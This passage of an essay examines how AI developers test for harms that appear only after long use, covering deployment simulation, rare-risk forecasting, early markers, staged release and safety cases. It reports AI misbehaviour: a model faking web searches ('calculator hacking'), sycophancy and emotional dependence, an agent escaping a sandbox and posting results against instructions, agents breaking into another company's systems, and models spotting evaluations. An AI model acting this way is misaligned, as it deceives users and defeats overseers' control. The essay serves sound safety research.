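Engineers face the same problem with parts that must last for years. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, give the example of a satellite whose makers have eight months to test components meant to last 10 or 15 years. Engineers often raise the temperature or voltage and then estimate the lifetime under normal conditions from

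normal lifetime = lifetime under stress × acceleration factor

The acceleration factor has to come from physics, chemistry or long experience with similar parts. A curve that fits the high-stress results very well can still give badly wrong predictions at normal stress. High stress can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and Escobar and Meeker cite a costly effort to eliminate one such failure.

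For a chat model, higher stress might mean a more insistent user. Cheng and colleagues found that models crossed a boundary in about half as many turns when the simulated patients adapted to the models' replies. This suggests an acceleration factor of about two, although a model that crosses a boundary at turn five with an insistent patient may never cross it with a calmer one. Testers could check whether both kinds of patient lead to the same breaches, and whether the models that fail soonest under pressure also fail soonest without it.

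Testers could shrink an agent's context window so that it overflows after one hour instead of ten. This would show what happens when the software drops an old instruction, but not whether the agent starts to overlook an instruction that remains in a very long context.

In tests with people, longer sessions or a more intense chatbot may not make up for a shorter trial. A person who fits a month of short conversations into one day has no time to change any habits. A more intense chatbot can even have less effect, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where attachment peaked at a moderate dose. In such a case, a test at the highest dose can make the product look safer than it is at the dose people receive.

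### Starting from a long history

Testers can see how a model behaves at turn 100 without running the first 99 turns. They take an existing conversation and have the new model write only the next reply. OpenAI uses this idea in *deployment simulation*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described in June 2026 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and keep each conversation up to the chosen message. The new model then writes one reply to each message. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. AI graders count how often each known kind occurs, and the researchers use these rates as their forecast. After release, the same graders assess replies from real conversations to check the forecast.

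Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They tested the method on past releases and on GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they improved the simulation after release but finalized the new forecasts before looking at the real rates.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had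 searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

The category most relevant to late-onset harms is probably emotional reliance, meaning replies that encourage harmful dependence. The simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 32.1. For replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, it forecast 3.1, and the real rate was 5.2. These errors may have a technical cause, because Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. But the forecasts would also be too low if the new model's own earlier replies made its later ones worse.

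The method can't capture that effect, because the older model wrote the earlier turns. Suppose a new model flatters the user a little more with each reply. By turn 100 of its own conversation, the flattery might be extreme. In the simulation, the new model reads 99 turns from a more restrained model and may well continue in the same tone. The method could also overstate the harm, since Menon and colleagues found that agents can continue bad behaviour that another model began. The user's messages are also responses to the older model, and a long history exists only if the user wanted to keep talking to it.

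Williams and colleagues measured part of this problem by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They estimate that, if the product were simulated perfectly, using the older model's conversations would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Both results are reassuring about typical conversations, but the researchers did not report separate results for long conversations. If only a small share of the sampled messages come from turn 100 or later, a problem confined to those turns would barely change the average. Testers could select long histories and compare the errors at turns 1, 10 and 100. They could also have the new model write the last 20 replies, with a simulated user writing the messages in between.

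Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and online services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model could have access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real ending over the simulated one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to guessing. But the original run is less useful when the new agent takes a different path, which becomes more likely the longer the agent works.

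Models also rarely seem to detect this kind of test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or part of an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. Realism matters for long tests because a model that detects a test may behave well however long the test runs.

Outside researchers can try a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

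### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a few prompts to many more. Because a model's replies vary, a prompt that usually produces a safe answer may produce a dangerous one once in 1,000 attempts. The probability of a dangerous answer, p, is the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can often calculate it without seeing a failure, by measuring how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.

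The researchers convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the statistics of extreme values suggests that the riskiest prompts will lie near a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n prompts should score at about the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n therefore gives the forecast:

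ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 elicits a harmful behavior 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Extending the line gives about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had seen nothing above 1% in testing should expect users who send 100,000 prompts to find one that elicits the behavior about one time in eight.

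The researchers tested forecasts at up to about 1,000 times the scale of the evaluation. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so a few unusual prompts can change them a lot. They also assume users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

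Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They use a steering vector to create an unsafe version of the model, collect k replies from it, and correct for the change:

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) over all k replies

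Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability that the original model would write the reply, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a case. This method takes 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute force, and 500 replies can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

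The same study shows that a single safe reply is weak evidence of safety. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

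Both methods help with rare harms but not late ones, because they extrapolate over the number of prompts or replies rather than the length of the conversation. If a harm cannot occur before turn 50, its elicitation probability is zero for every opening prompt, so testing a thousand of them gives no trend to extrapolate. Testers could use 50-turn histories as the prompts and forecast the worst of many conversations at turn 50, but that forecast would not extend to turn 200.

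Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, but they explain how to extend their method to whole conversations with a simulated user. The correction is then the product of the ratios P/Q from every turn, which can be very unstable. If the ratio at each turn were equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, then after 50 turns a few conversations would carry nearly all the weight, and 70,000 conversations would give about as much information as one conversation without any correction.

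### Early markers

A test can also end early if something measurable at the start reliably predicts the later harm. Drug trials often rely on such markers, but they sometimes mislead. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo. Two of them, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

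A marker can therefore predict harm in individual patients and still be misleading about a treatment. To replace the final outcome, it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome:

P(harm | marker, treatment) = P(harm | marker)

Once researchers know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs failed this condition because they could themselves cause dangerous heart rhythms.

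An early marker may predict which users of a companion app will become dependent without showing which version of the chatbot causes more dependence. Suppose that users who feel sad when conversations end during their first week are more likely to be dependent six months later. If the developer then trains the chatbot to say goodbye more cheerfully, users may feel less sad but become just as dependent. To show that the marker works for comparing chatbots, testers would need to run long trials of several versions and find that those with the worst early scores also caused the most dependence later.

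The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that a short test's usefulness depends on what it measures. In the first session, people who discussed their emotions found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than those who discussed policy, but averaged over the month there was no significant difference. Reliance on the chatbot was a better early marker, with the group that discussed emotions scoring 7.2 points higher in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. That group was also more willing to share personal information, by 4.2 points at first and 9.3 points by the end, so a one-week test would have found less than half of the final difference.

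These comparisons show only whether an early score predicts a later score on the same scale. The trial found that the chatbot's warmth did not affect mental health, so it cannot show which early scores would predict harm to mental health from a chatbot's warmth.

For agents, one possible early sign is how the simulated towns in Akkil and colleagues' study diverged in the first week, but the researchers identified it after they knew the outcomes. In chat, the monitor built by Li and colleagues typically warned only two rounds before a failure. Even a perfect monitor with two rounds' notice would shorten an eight-round test only to about six rounds.

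### Faster clocks and simulated users

Washing machines stand idle for most of the week, so engineers can shorten a test by running them more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, provided that the bearing still lasts for the same number of loads. That assumption would fail if the bearing rusted between washes, because running more loads does not make rust form faster.

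The same approach works for an agent if the harm depends on how much it has read, written or stored. Testers can give it six months of email in a day by skipping idle time such as nights and weekends. But they also have to reproduce anything that depends on the calendar. If the company deletes backups after 30 days, the test has to delete them after 30 simulated days, or it will make damage look easier to repair than it is. Testers also can't speed up live information. Akkil and colleagues' agents, for example, could use current news and weather, which testers would have to replace with recordings or invented events to run a faster test.

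Testers can't speed up time for real people, so they replace them with simulated users. This is the only shortcut that can cover months of a person's life in a few hours, but the simulator has to reproduce how people change as well as how they write. If a simulated user's dependence score grows by 3% a day when the real rate is 2%, it doubles in 23 days instead of 35. A small error in the daily rate can therefore shift the estimated onset of harm by weeks. The same caution applies to the finding by Shen and colleagues that the risks of AI companions settled after about 20 simulated days.

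Researchers could test a simulator by having it repeat a trial whose results are known. For example, it should reproduce how participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial gradually lost interest in the warmer chatbots while becoming sadder to leave them. If it predicted those results without having seen them, its predictions for the first four weeks would deserve some trust. Its predictions for month six would remain untested until somebody ran a six-month trial.

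### Matching the shortcut to the delay

The table shows which shortcuts can cover a delay in each of the three places where one can arise.

| Shortcut | Delay in the context | Delay in memory or files | Delay in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dose | Yes, if more pressure brings on the same failures sooner | Yes, if the harm depends on how much the agent has stored | Only if the effect keeps rising with the dose and needs no calendar time |
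| Starting from a long history | Yes, except for drift caused by the new model's own replies | Only with a copy of the memory and files from that time | No, though it can show how the model treats a user who has already changed |
| Forecasting from a small test | No, only rare harms at lengths already tested | No, only rare harms at amounts of memory already tested | No |
| Early marker | Yes, after long runs with several models | Yes, after long runs with several memory systems | Yes, after long trials with several versions |
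| Faster clock | Yes | Yes, if the test reproduces events that depend on the calendar | No |
| Simulated users | Yes, if they respond to the model as people do | Yes, if they return with realistic requests | Only for periods checked against real people |

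## What can be declared safe before release?

Testers can usually check a shortcut only against a completed long test, and companies have little time for long tests before a release. Outside testers often get a new model for only a week or two, and a rival may overtake it within two months. In that time, a company can gather evidence that its product is safe for a stated length of use, but not that it is safe without qualification. Evidence about longer use has to come from people who already have the product, and people disagree about whether that is acceptable.

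### A week or two with the model

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected what testers and companies have published about access to models before release. Much of it comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong, but most quote the original documents.

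| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
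| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list leaves out the many models with no published testing time, so it cannot give an industry average. Some testers have had longer. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside experts tested GPT-4o for several months before its launch in May 2024. But they worked with successive snapshots during training, so they did not have months with any one version.

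Short access to a model can rule out a test that would be quick to run, because the test must first be developed. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It expected developing the right experiments to take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment.

Evaluators can simulate months of an agent's work in a week, but if the change takes place in the user, a week of access allows at most a week of use. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The trial by Kirk and colleagues held sessions on 20 weekdays, so it would fill that minimum, leaving no time to recruit participants or analyse the results.

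While a company tests a model, other companies release better ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, only 16 days separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from o3. A company that tested each model for nine months would typically see the lead change five or six times before release.

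A model can stay in use after it loses the lead, though. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about 15 months before GPT-5 replaced it. A nine-month study that began on its launch day would have finished with almost six months of use left. The results might still have been hard to apply, because OpenAI kept updating the model under the same name.

### Two claims from one test

Companies in aviation and nuclear power support their safety claims with a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For late-onset harms, the context has to include how long people will use the system.

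Suppose a company tests an agent that handles email for small law firms. The company makes 600 independent runs on tasks drawn at random from a pilot. It decides in advance to stop 300 runs after 12 hours, 240 after 24 hours and 60 after 48 hours. Reviewers find no leaks of client data. To check the reviewers, the company plants leaks in some of the transcripts, and the reviewers catch 90% of the planted leaks.

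The company could advertise its results like this:

> Our agent has worked for more than 12,000 hours without leaking a single client's data.

Or it could write:

> We tested version 3.2 on email for small law firms, with its memory cleared between runs. With 95% confidence, at most 1.1% of runs leak client data within 24 hours, and at most 5.6% within 48 hours. We have not tested longer runs, runs with saved memory, or attempts to extract data.

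The second claim follows from the rule of three. Because 300 runs lasted at least 24 hours, the upper bound on the rate of leaks that the reviewers would have noticed is 3/300, or 1%. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for the leaks they would have missed raises the bound to 1.1%. Only 60 runs reached 48 hours, so the same calculation gives a bound of 5.6%.

The first claim fits the data equally well, but it omits that half the runs ended after 12 hours. A law firm that wants to leave the agent running for a week could easily take it as reassurance. The firm can see from the second claim that nobody has tested the agent for a week. But a company that publishes the second claim will look less safe than a competitor that publishes the first, so companies may not publish the second voluntarily.

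The conditions may need to be narrower still. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, tie a self-driving car's record to a specific set of operating conditions, such as version 5.2 driving at junctions with traffic lights, in a city, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres per second. They treat a different speed range as a different set of conditions. Likewise, hours 36 to 48 of an agent's run should count as different conditions from hours 0 to 12.

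Companies also need to record what kind of failure occurred. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a safety monitor makes two needless interventions and misses two dangers in 50,000 decisions. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell whether the monitor had missed four dangers or none. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

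### Should users be part of the test?

After its long-running model escaped from a sandbox during internal use, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. It therefore wants companies to begin with limited, monitored use that they can pause or reverse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by its own employees, and release to others. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

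Employees can use a model for months, longer than most outside testers get, so they may well discover that an agent misbehaves on its second day of work. But they are a poor sample for harms that develop in the user, because they don't include vulnerable groups such as lonely 14-year-olds.

Even limited use can have effects that nobody can reverse. When OpenAI's model posted its results on a public website against instructions, the company quickly closed the post. Other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the benchmark cited it. One of those came from Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post while another company was evaluating the model. The information was harmless, but a patient's medical record could have spread the same way.

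Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, opposes this kind of testing in *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022). Because road testing alone is too expensive, developers try to build up evidence mile by mile or deploy cars in phases. Koopman considers it unsafe to test cars without a human driver, even if developers start with only a few, because pedestrians would bear the risk before anyone had evidence that it was acceptable. The same argument applies to an AI agent if a company stops requiring human approval for each action in order to find out whether that approval is needed.

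Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that Koopman and his colleagues have themselves advocated collecting safety data throughout a car's operation. The disagreement is about how much evidence a company needs before it removes a safeguard.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no small team, however skilled, can discover a model's full capabilities and risks as the internet will after release. OpenAI starts from nearly the same premise, but Mowshowitz concludes that companies should set stricter thresholds before release, to leave a margin for what their testers missed. This seems the better response for irreversible harms, because discovering the problem after release does not help the people already affected. For late-onset harms, however, a short test that finds no harm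 gives no basis for deciding how large that margin should be.

Keeping a model unreleased does not fully protect outsiders either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

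Both sides can find support in an earlier case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. It later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

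The quick withdrawal supports OpenAI's view that releases should be reversible. The company had already tried the update on a small group, but that trial did not prevent the problem because it measured whether people liked the replies. Users could see the flattery in single answers, so it was not a late-onset harm. A short test for sycophancy would probably have found it, while a longer trial based on the same approval ratings might not have.

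### How far a safe record reaches

Bishop and colleagues turn staged deployment into a calculation, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*. A company starts with enough confidence to allow a small amount of use. If nothing goes wrong, its confidence grows, which justifies more use, and so on.

Suppose that a system has completed an amount of use T without harm, and the company wants to know the chance that the next kT will also be free of harm. The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault capable of causing the harm. If it does have such a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got through T without harm anyway. The chance that it would get through both periods is then x^(1+k), assuming that every unit of use carries the same risk. By Bayes' theorem,

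P(no harm in the next kT) = [P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The assessor does not know x, so, following conservative Bayesian inference, she uses the value that gives the lowest answer. If P is 90% and k is 5, that value is about 0.69 and the answer is 94%. Without the safe record, she could guarantee only 90% over a long period.

The table shows how confident she must be at the start to claim a 95% chance of no harm.

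| Future use compared with past use | Required starting confidence |
|---|---|
| 4% as much | 7% |
| 20% as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| 5 times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

To make a claim about the distant future, an assessor needs nearly all the confidence before the first day of use, which is hard to achieve for a language model. An assessor who gives a model a 7% chance of having no relevant fault could use a year without failures to support a claim about the next two weeks, if the amount of use stayed the same.

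She could start from confidence that the failure rate is very low rather than zero. Bishop and colleagues show that this gives nearly the same result if the period is short enough that the remaining risk is negligible. In either version, she loses that confidence after one harmful event. The method is therefore better suited to serious harms that should never happen in early use, such as the deletion of a hospital's records, than to mild ones that are bound to affect somebody.

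A growing number of users also shortens the period that the record covers. If k is 5 and the number of users stays constant, two clean months support ten more. If the company adds the same number of users every month, the future period that a clean record covers is

√(k + 1) − 1

times as long as the past one, which is about 1.45 for k = 5. A clean year then supports about another year and a half. If the number of users doubles every month, total use reaches six times its current level after log₂ 6, or about 2.6 months. Waiting longer does not extend that period, because new use accumulates as fast as the evidence.

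A sudden release exceeds what the test can support much sooner. Suppose 1,000 people use a product for 60 days without harm, which is 60,000 user-days. With k = 5, this supports a claim about the next 300,000 user-days. If the company then releases the product to a million daily users, they will reach that total in about seven hours.

### Giving the first users a head start

This calculation assumes a constant hazard, which a late-onset harm does not have. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a car's record in summer to predict its safety in winter. For the same reason, a company should not use a million people's first week to predict their tenth week.

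Most users of a fast-growing product are new. If the number of users doubles every month and nobody leaves, only about 3% of them have used the product for more than five months. The company may therefore have data on a lot of total use but very little evidence about what happens in a user's sixth month.

Staged deployment can still work if the first group is smaller than the rest and has used the system for longer. Suppose that from day 60 of use, each user of an app has a 0.1% daily chance of harm. The company gives the app to 1,000 volunteers and releases it to a million other people 30 days later. Once the volunteers reach day 60, about one of them is harmed each day. If the company needs ten days to notice, about ten volunteers will have been harmed, but everyone else will be on day 40, which leaves 20 days to withdraw the app. If the million had started with the volunteers, about 10,000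 of them would have been harmed in the same ten days.

The head start must be longer than the time the company takes to notice the harm and stop everyone else's exposure, but it can be shorter than the onset time. The M3 rule in drug testing similarly keeps the animals ahead of the people.

Onset times vary, so the most susceptible of a million users may be harmed earlier than anyone in a group of 1,000. The head start therefore needs a margin, and the first group should include people who are likely to be vulnerable, although that raises ethical difficulties. The company also has to follow up the volunteers who leave.

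A cap on exposure offers stronger protection. A company could limit agents to 48 hours, the longest run it has tested, while letting a few customers run theirs for 96 hours on disposable copies of their files. If those runs go well, it could raise the limit for everyone. The cap is a minor inconvenience if customers can divide a job into shorter sessions, but it rules out work that requires an agent to run uninterrupted for a week.

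Caps on use are harder to justify for a companion app because losing access can itself cause distress. A company could limit daily use from the start, but it would need evidence that this delays or prevents the harm. The year-long surveys of chatbot users cannot provide that evidence.

### When the model changes

The company in these examples never changes its product. In practice, AI companies update theirs often, and Bishop and colleagues' method applies only between updates unless the company can show that an update has not made the system less safe.

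*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence an old record provides when such a belief is uncertain. In its example, an assessor wants to use a self-driving car's safe record in winter to support a claim about summer. For each season, she is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one traffic scenario in 10,000. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so she is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

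She wants to claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the method gives her 84.4% confidence. Including 1,000 earlier winter scenarios, also without a failure, raises this to about 89.9%. The winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove her doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

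Here the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. If a change of season reduces the value of old evidence to about an eighth, retraining a language model could easily reduce it further. An assessor can count rainy days but has no similar way to establish that a retrained model is no worse in any respect that matters. The GPT-4o update changed how the model behaved toward users under the same name. Hu and colleagues also found that safety training can move a model's remaining failures to later turns.

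Harms that develop in the user are a partial exception, because a person's exposure continues when the model changes. Someone who becomes dependent on one version of a chatbot may remain dependent on the next. Companies should count exposure from a person's first use of the product and record which versions that person used. They could then see whether dependence keeps rising across updates, although they would have difficulty telling which version caused it.

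### What current rules require

The European code's 20 business days is the clearest figure in current rules, but this is the time available for an evaluation, not the length of any run. A team could spend all 20 days on five-minute conversations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations that miclchen also quotes, gives the same number of days for substantially new systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it intends to comply with the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. This requirement is probably more useful for late-onset harms than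 the six-month review, since connecting an agent to a permanent memory could suddenly create such a harm.

California's law focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines by the damage from a single incident, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A chatbot that gradually harmed thousands of users in separate conversations would probably not meet that definition. Another California law, on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. This requirement does not limit how long they can use the chatbot, and it does not address use that builds up over weeks.

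Company policies have similar gaps. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies and finds that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. This schedule sets when tests take place, but not how much exposure each test covers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a risk must meet several criteria to qualify for the company's main tracking process, including being "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow but permanent harm could qualify, but emotional dependence that takes months to develop and months to fade would not. The framework lists long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, as a subject for research rather than a tracked risk.

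OpenAI has since proposed stricter requirements in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI systems harder to assess than aircraft or reactors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three* notes that the guidelines cover this training but not internal or external deployment. The guidelines recommend records that an agent cannot alter and a live monitor that can pause a run. Both would also help to establish when harms begin after release.

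Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits. They argue that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. Such standards could also make it easier to publish bounded safety claims. But a trigger based on capability would miss some late-onset harms, because the same model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for example when a company lets it run for a month instead of a day.

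Outside assessors are also getting more time. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months and that Transluce will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. He welcomes the assessments but says the access falls well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, which was the same access as employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects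 to deepen the arrangements over time.

Four months is long enough to study agents that run for weeks. Apollo will assess the claim, among others, that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. To judge what this claim means for a customer, readers will need to know how many sessions it covers, how long they lasted, and what share of such attempts the monitors would have caught.
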